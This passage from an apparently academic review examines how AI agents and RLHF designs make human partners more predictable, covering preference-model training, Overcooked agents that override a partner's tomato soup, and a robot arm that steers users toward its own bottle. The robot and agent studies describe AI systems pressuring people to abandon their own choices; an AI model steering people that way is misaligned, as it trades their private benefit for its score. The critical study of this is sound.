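Designers can also ask people openly to be more predictable. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tests this in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people compare two pieces of behavior and an algorithm infers what they want from their answers. The algorithm has to assume a rule by which people turn their wishes into answers, and if they use a different one, it will infer their wishes incorrectly.

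The study compared two main rules. Under partial return, people prefer the piece of behavior that collects more reward while they watch. Under regret, they prefer the one that strays less from the best possible decisions. In a simple version of the delivery game, a vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for each coin and earns 50 for reaching its destination, six moves away. One path makes three moves in the wrong direction and collects three coins, for a total of 0 points so far. The other makes three moves straight toward the destination, for −3 points.

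Partial return favors the coins by 3 points. But the first vehicle now needs nine more moves and will finish with 41 points, while the second needs three and will finish with 44, so regret favors the direct path by 3 points. The usual formula turns a difference d into a probability of

1/(1 + e^(−d))

which is about 95 percent here. Two people with identical goals would therefore give opposite answers about 90 percent of the time, depending on which rule they followed.

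Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained ten people to follow each of two rules, regret and partial return, and compared them with an untrained group. Both kinds of training made answers fit the intended rule significantly better. Training in regret helped the algorithm learn a reward that led to good behavior, but training in partial return made the results worse than with untrained people, even though it had made people easier for the algorithm's model to predict.

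The researchers then trained other participants in the delivery game and asked for their judgments in a new spaceship game. Only the partial-return training affected people's answers in the new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning a second game tired people out. Participants trained in regret reported significantly more trouble focusing and following the rule. This is some of the most direct evidence here that adjusting takes effort, although it comes from small groups and self-reports.

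The training aimed to change how people express their wishes, not the wishes themselves. If it succeeds, private benefit stays the same, and the person gains as long as the better-trained system is worth the effort. The experiments couldn't test this fully because the researchers gave everyone the same goal in advance. The designer could often make the effort instead. Untrained people's answers already fit regret better than trained people's answers fit partial return, so a designer who chose an algorithm based on regret would have less reason to train people.

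A lighter method is to change the question, which requires almost no effort from the person, though they may not notice that it is steering their answers. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved answers slightly but significantly toward partial return, while asking which reflected "better decision-making" had no significant effect in the same game.

### Preferences the score leaves out

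An agent can also leave a person worse off for having an unusual preference. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) built an Overcooked kitchen with orders for onion soup and tomato soup. The tomatoes were far away, so onion soup earned more in the time available. The researchers used Fictitious Co-Play to train an agent, whose training partners had all learned to make only onion soup. When the agent met a partner who was filling a pot with tomatoes, it added onions to the pot, which made a mixed soup worth nothing.

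The person's plan failed and the joint score fell too, so the agent did not gain at the person's expense. It had never learned to work with such a partner, but its failure puts pressure on the person to change. The figures below compare people who preferred onions with a scripted partner who only places tomatoes.

| Agent | Score with the tomato script | Score with people who preferred onions |
|---|---|---|
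| Fictitious Co-Play | 15.6 | 343.7 |
| MEP | 20.1 | 325.1 |
| TrajDiv | 23.3 | 334.7 |
| HSP | 277.9 | 340.3 |

The gap between the two columns is 328 points with the Fictitious Co-Play agent and 62 with HSP, the paper's own method. These are only rough estimates of the points lost by insisting on tomatoes, because the script and the people also differed in other ways, but most of the loss seems to come from the agent rather than the distance to the tomatoes. A person playing with the Fictitious Co-Play agent might well give up on tomato soup, and an observer who saw only the rising score would conclude that the pair had learned to cooperate.

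HSP, short for Hidden-Utility Self-Play, prepares the agent by giving some training partners private rewards. Each partner's reward is a weighted sum of events in the game:

R_w = Σ w(k) φ(k)

where φ(k) records whether event k happened, such as picking up a tomato, and w(k) is how much the partner likes or dislikes it. Yu and colleagues draw the weights at random, train a partner for each set, and keep the partners who behave most differently. The final agent then learns to work with these partners and with others trained for the ordinary score.

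The agent still trains only for the ordinary score, which doesn't include the partner's private reward. It helps with tomato soup because the training partners keep making it whatever the agent does, so helping is the best way to earn points. HSP therefore gives the agent a reason to accommodate a preference that the partner will stick to, but not one that the partner could be led to give up.

Yu and colleagues also tested the agents with 60 people, divided among five kitchens. In the tomato kitchen, HSP added an onion to a pot containing tomatoes 0.21 times a game on average, compared with 0.37 to 0.41 for the other agents. It was also the only agent that ever added the right ingredient to such a pot. During free play, people ranked HSP the most helpful. Yu and colleagues give this ranking more weight than the score, because a person with unusual preferences may choose to play in a way that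 earns less.

A person's role can also change while the score stays the same. In the Overcooked study in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, people working with an agent took over deliveries but their scores stayed flat, while pairs of humans steadily improved over 20 rounds. The researchers attribute the flat scores to the agent's ability to do most of the work alone, which hid whatever the people were learning.

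With ΔJ close to zero, the accounting rule reduces to ΔB − C, and the study measured neither term. People may have enjoyed deliveries more than loading onions, or felt that they were finally contributing. They may also have taken the only job the agent left open. The study also doesn't report whether they became more predictable, so it shows only that a person's behavior can change while the score stays flat.

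### Robots that lead people away from their choice

HSP trains with partners who never give in. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) built a robot that tries to find out whether a person will give in. Participants used a joystick to direct a robot arm as it cleared two bottles from a table. The researchers asked each person which bottle they wanted to take first, then made the other bottle the robot's better goal, worth 11 points instead of 10.

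The robot assumes that at each step the person switches to the goal the robot seems to be heading for with probability α, and otherwise keeps their own. It estimates α and the person's current goal from their joystick input. If the person keeps pushing the other way, the robot concludes that α is low and usually switches to the person's goal. If the person starts to follow, the robot continues toward its own goal.

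In this task only the robot moves the arm, so a robot rewarded only for task points would ignore the joystick. Nikolaidis and colleagues therefore subtract up to 0.32 points for each step on which the robot appears to be going for a different bottle from the person. A robot helping to carry a table wouldn't need this penalty, because a table doesn't move if the two carriers push equally hard in opposite directions. People have some protection when the task can't succeed without them, but much less when the agent can finish it alone.

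Ignoring the robot's preference for early rewards, it can gain the extra point by disagreeing for three steps, since the penalties total 0.96, but four steps would be too many, since they total 1.28. Even with this limit, some simulated users who never changed their minds ended up with the robot's bottle. They had started by moving straight ahead, and the robot was already close to its own goal by the time it recognized theirs.

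The study had 51 participants, who each cleared the table three times with one version of the robot.

| Robot | People | What happened | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the person | 17 | 15 took their preferred bottle all three times | Highest on average |
| Adapts to the person's willingness to change | 16 | 12 switched at least once, and 9 ended with the robot's bottle | 3.94 out of 5, not significantly different from the robot that follows |
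| Always takes its own bottle | 18 | The robot always reached its goal | Significantly lower than for the adaptive robot |

The adaptive robot scored significantly more points than the robot that followed people, and fewer than the one that ignored them. Nikolaidis and colleagues conclude that it improved performance while keeping people's trust. This is reasonable evidence that people will tolerate some guidance. But the trust average combines people the robot led with people it followed, and groups of 16 and 17 are too small to show that two levels of trust are equal.

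It's also unclear what the people gained. The other bottle was better only in the robot's settings, and the researchers picked it because the participant had not. Suppose taking their own bottle first is worth 1.5 points to a person. If they switch after two steps, the robot earns 11 − 0.64 = 10.36, more than the 10 it would have earned by following them. The person gains 1 joint point but loses 1.5 in private benefit, a net loss of 0.5 before counting any effort. The penalty doesn't include this loss because it stops as soon as the person changes their goal.

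A person can gain by following a real robot if it knows something useful, such as that one bottle is too heavy to lift safely. Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017), in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, argue that a robot with better information should act as an equal partner rather than always follow the person. They report similar results for performance and trust when people and robots moved objects together and when they had to get past each other. They also describe a robot that can fail on purpose to show the person why its plan is better. The pair does worse on that attempt, but the person gets a reason to change and can judge it for themselves.

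### Making the agent the predictable one

Partners need to know what each other will do, and the agent can provide some of that certainty by making its own behavior predictable. In Glover and Dixon's experiment, people responded faster to an artificial partner, a drawn hand, when its timing was regular. Sabu and colleagues also describe studies of joint grasping in which the leader reduced their own variability so that the follower could predict them, and an agent could do the same.

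A consistent agent doesn't always give the person more freedom. If both have to go the same way around the counter and the agent always goes clockwise, the person has to go clockwise too. The person gains more freedom when the two have separate jobs. If the agent always serves the soup, the person is free to choose the ingredients, as long as the agent will serve whatever they cook.

Suppose the agent in the second case above could follow a routine so that the person didn't have to. The joint reward would rise from 8 to 8.6, and the person would need 0.2 points of effort to learn the agent's habits. The person would gain 0.4, compared with a loss of 2.5 if they followed a routine themselves. But an agent trained only on joint reward would still choose to simplify the person's behavior, because that raises the joint reward by 1 instead of 0.6. The designer has to rule that option out or count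 the person's losses.

Better still, the person could choose the agent's routine, for instance by telling it to stay near the plates or keep out of the corridor. They would then know what to expect. But they could choose badly, and the pair might get less reward than if the agent had picked its own role.

Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues describe a way to do this by demonstration. In cross-training, a person and a robot first practice their own roles in a virtual setting, then swap so that the person can show the robot what they want from it. The robot learns from both stages. Cross-training significantly improved measures of how smoothly the team worked, and people rated the robot's performance and their trust in it more highly. But the person has to spend time on training, and the researchers note that complex tasks can require many tedious rounds. For this reason, they also tried sorting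 people into a few types and having the robot work out its partner's type.

Someone outside the pair may also be worse off. A third person who uses the same kitchen earns nothing from the soups, so their ΔJ is zero and a higher score doesn't compensate them for any loss. If the two cooks settle into a routine that keeps them both in front of the sink, the third person may no longer be able to reach it. One way to measure this is to count the places the third person can reach within ten steps, before and after the pair settles into its routine. The count may fall, or it may rise because the third person can plan around a predictable pair.

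### How to tell the cases apart

Joint reward alone can't distinguish the two cases in the accounting rule, but four tests would help.

The most direct test is whether the person would choose the change if they understood it. Researchers could let people try both ways of working, show them the score for each, and ask them to choose without the agent present to resist their choice. The joint-action experiments come closest to this, since participants knew the rules and steadied their own behavior without pressure from a machine. Nikolaidis and colleagues interviewed people who had switched bottles, and all but one gave reasons connected with what the robot did. This shows that the robot caused the change, but not that people would have chosen it with full knowledge. Yu and colleagues' rankings show which agent people preferred, but not whether they would choose a particular change in their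 own behavior.

A second test is whether the person can go back to their old behavior. Woźniak and Knoblich provide some evidence, because each participant both cooperated and competed in one session. In the two experiments without speech, people chose more predictably when cooperating than when competing, so they could turn the behavior on and off. But in the experiment with signals, pairs that competed first did worse when they cooperated afterwards, which suggests that habits can carry over even within an hour, and an agent might work with someone for months. Researchers could test reversal after that time by asking the person to return to their old role and counting how many games the pair needs to recover its earlier score. A slow recovery could also mean that the pair is stuck in the new roles, so researchers should ask the person whether they wanted to return.

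Researchers should also check how well the person works with others afterwards, because the first pair's score doesn't show any harm from a convention that only those two partners share. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether training carried over to a new task, but did not test it with a new partner. In the Overcooked study where people took over deliveries, each person stayed with one agent. The researchers could have added a few rounds with an unfamiliar human before and after the sessions with the agent, and compared the change with that of people who had practiced alone.

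The last test is whether the person still acts on information that only they have. Researchers can check this with policy complexity, but not with entropy alone. The rock-paper-scissors game allows an even simpler check. A silent pair can match on at most 10 of 18 trials on average, so a pair that keeps scoring well above that must be sharing private information. Woźniak and Knoblich's speaking pairs easily passed this check. For a human and an agent, researchers could occasionally give the person information that makes the usual routine a mistake, then see whether the person departs from the routine and whether the agent lets them.
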